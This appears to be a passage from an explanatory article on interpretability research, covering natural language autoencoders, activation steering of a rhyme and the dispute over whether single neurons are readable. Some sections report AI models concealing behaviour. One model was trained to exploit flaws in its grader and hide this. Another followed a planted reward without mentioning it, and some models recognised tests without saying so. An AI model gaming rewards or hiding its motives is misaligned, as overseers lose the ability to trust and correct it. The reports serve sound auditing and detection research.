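where h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose that four activations are the single numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, whose average is 5. Their squared distances from the average are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. If the reconstructions are 4, 4, 6 and 7, the squared errors are 4, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 5. The FVE is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

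The first stage of training reached an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Even at 0.75, the typical error is half as large as the typical distance from the average, because FVE uses squared distances and the square root of the unexplained 0.25 is 0.5.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. The researchers usually read descriptions for only part of a long conversation.

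### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on a line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally followed it with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggested that the model had prepared the rhyme in advance, as Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

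The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a difference Δ. They then added Δ to the target model's real activations at the line break:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change.

When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The change worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may have been spread over several tokens or had more influence at another layer.

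The experiment shows that activations at the line break affect the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that they contain a plan, because adding something related to "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" whatever it was doing before. The researchers acknowledge this and give another example that avoids the problem. They asked the model for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the instructions that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, odd answers became more common. The edit changed only the words about reward, so it did not simply insert the new answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

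### Identifying an activation and describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction does not show that a description is true. To rebuild a set of activations, the reconstructor needs only enough information to distinguish them from others, not information about what they do.

In their example, the first part of a description says that the activations occur with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor, which it may be, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might also leave it unchanged. Changing the activations could distinguish these versions, because they predict different effects.

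In the Dallas question, too, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first shows how Texas contributes to the answer. Both phrases would get the same score if a reconstructor recovered the same activations from them.

Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support the objection. In early experiments without the preparatory training, the descriptions sometimes became garbled while the FVE continued to rise. The finished systems also made false claims about the text the target had been reading, and the rate of these errors stayed about the same throughout training although the reconstructions improved. Deleting a true claim from a description usually, but not always, harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. However, these claims were all about the text, not about what the target was doing with it.

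The objection is less damaging to the rhyme experiment, where the evidence was the change in the model's output, not the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that even a successful edit can be interpreted in more than one way. The activations that were edited in the reward experiment might represent a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the same edit could affect any of these in the same way.

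They suggest reporting the two kinds of claim separately, and marking claims about what the activations do as hypotheses until researchers have tested them with an intervention. The first step, editing such a claim and checking whether the reconstruction changes, can be automated. If the reconstruction does not change, the score does not support the claim. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

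### How the developers check the descriptions

Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that the descriptions can be wrong and that errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text. Its researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens and try to confirm them in other ways.

For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its internal activity referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model wrote anything in it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. These mismatched pairs confirmed the suspicion independently of the descriptions.

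In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool returned its result and influenced the answer more than the tool's output did.

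Such confirmation is hardest to get on whether a model is hiding something, the question that most interests safety researchers. Anthropic used the method to estimate how often its models recognise that they are being tested. The descriptions indicated this recognition on 26% of problems in a well-known programming test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The model rarely mentioned being tested in what it wrote.

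The percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They took descriptions at 50 tokens in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 descriptions would therefore flag about 5% of conversations. The researchers consider the figures useful for comparing conditions, but not as estimates of how often a model believes it is being tested.

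As expected, rewriting test questions to seem more realistic generally lowered the figure, and adding activations associated with being tested raised it. Šekrst and Geld reply that activations representing artificial wording or the format of exam questions would respond in the same way. The evidence shows that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested.

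The developers also tested the method on a model whose hidden motive they already knew, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. The model had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Another model acted as auditor and had to find the underlying motive without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

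That is an improvement, although the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The verbalizer was itself a copy of the deceptive model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the supposed flaws. It might have drawn some of its descriptions from that knowledge instead of from the activations. An auditor would benefit either way, but only descriptions drawn from the activations would be evidence about what the model was computing when it wrote the recipe.

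### The dispute over single neurons

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and natural language autoencoders all depend on an extra network that might misrepresent the original. Researchers adopted them because single neurons seemed unreadable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that this had been a mistake. It challenges evidence that Cammarata had helped to produce.

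The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now interprets it as detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that have since become standard, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret.

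Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used an older model and cruder tools, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

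On this account, many of the remaining mixtures arise because neurons develop gradually during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

The 90% is a rough estimate, as Cammarata acknowledges. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A researcher could count each neuron as having one broad job or several narrow ones.

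In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replace some of these judgements with measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parts for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those parts to zero, the model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

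That test is fairly easy with random text, because a vague description such as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most others. In a harder second test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair.

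### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

Anthropic published related evidence in November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines what each neuron adds to the model as well as what activates it. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the information that later layers receive, so its effect on the rest of the model is simple to write down. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into words with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers.

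One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, was active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron added "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of what activated the neuron did not mention the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

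The 1% is not directly comparable with Cammarata's figures, because it concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion, even if the neuron adds something unrelated on another. A readable neuron may also explain little. In the example, knowing that a neuron added "John" does not reveal how the model connected the name with password cracking.

### Objections and what readable neurons would change

Some researchers do not accept the new claims. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped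 Prove AI* (2026).

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because labelling a part is much easier than explaining how the parts work together. Even a small share of unexplained neurons can leave many answers partly unexplained. If researchers understand 97% of poles, and an answer depends on 50 chosen independently, the chance that they understand all 50 is 0.97^50, or about 22%.

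There may also be far more than 50. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in their error to 2.9% or less. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which supports the idea that larger models use their neurons more selectively. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many for each token as the smallest. Each neuron might be easier to interpret, but the full list for one answer would be much longer.

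If most neurons do turn out to be readable, the greatest practical benefit would be that researchers could trace a model's reasons without a replacement network. They would no longer have to wonder whether the replacement works like the original, although they would still have to test their interpretations by changing the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have already built a method that traces influence from neuron to neuron in the original model. They found that neurons give as sparse an account of a model's activity as sparse autoencoders do.

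Using neurons also requires no extra training or labelled examples. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to find behaviours that others had deliberately hidden in models, and to test methods for making a model forget dangerous information. Most of these methods appeared to hide the information instead.

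Descriptions of neurons are least reliable for rare inputs and weak activations. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron for Colorado that is occasionally active for tornadoes, and a description based on common examples could easily omit the tornadoes. Their 2.9% is also an average over ordinary text. A model might rely on its weaker activations for a few unusual questions while barely changing that average, just as a classifier can get a rare group of images wrong and still score well. To explain one strange answer, researchers could repeat the removal test on that prompt alone. If deleting the weak activations changes the answer, the strongly active neurons are not enough to explain it.
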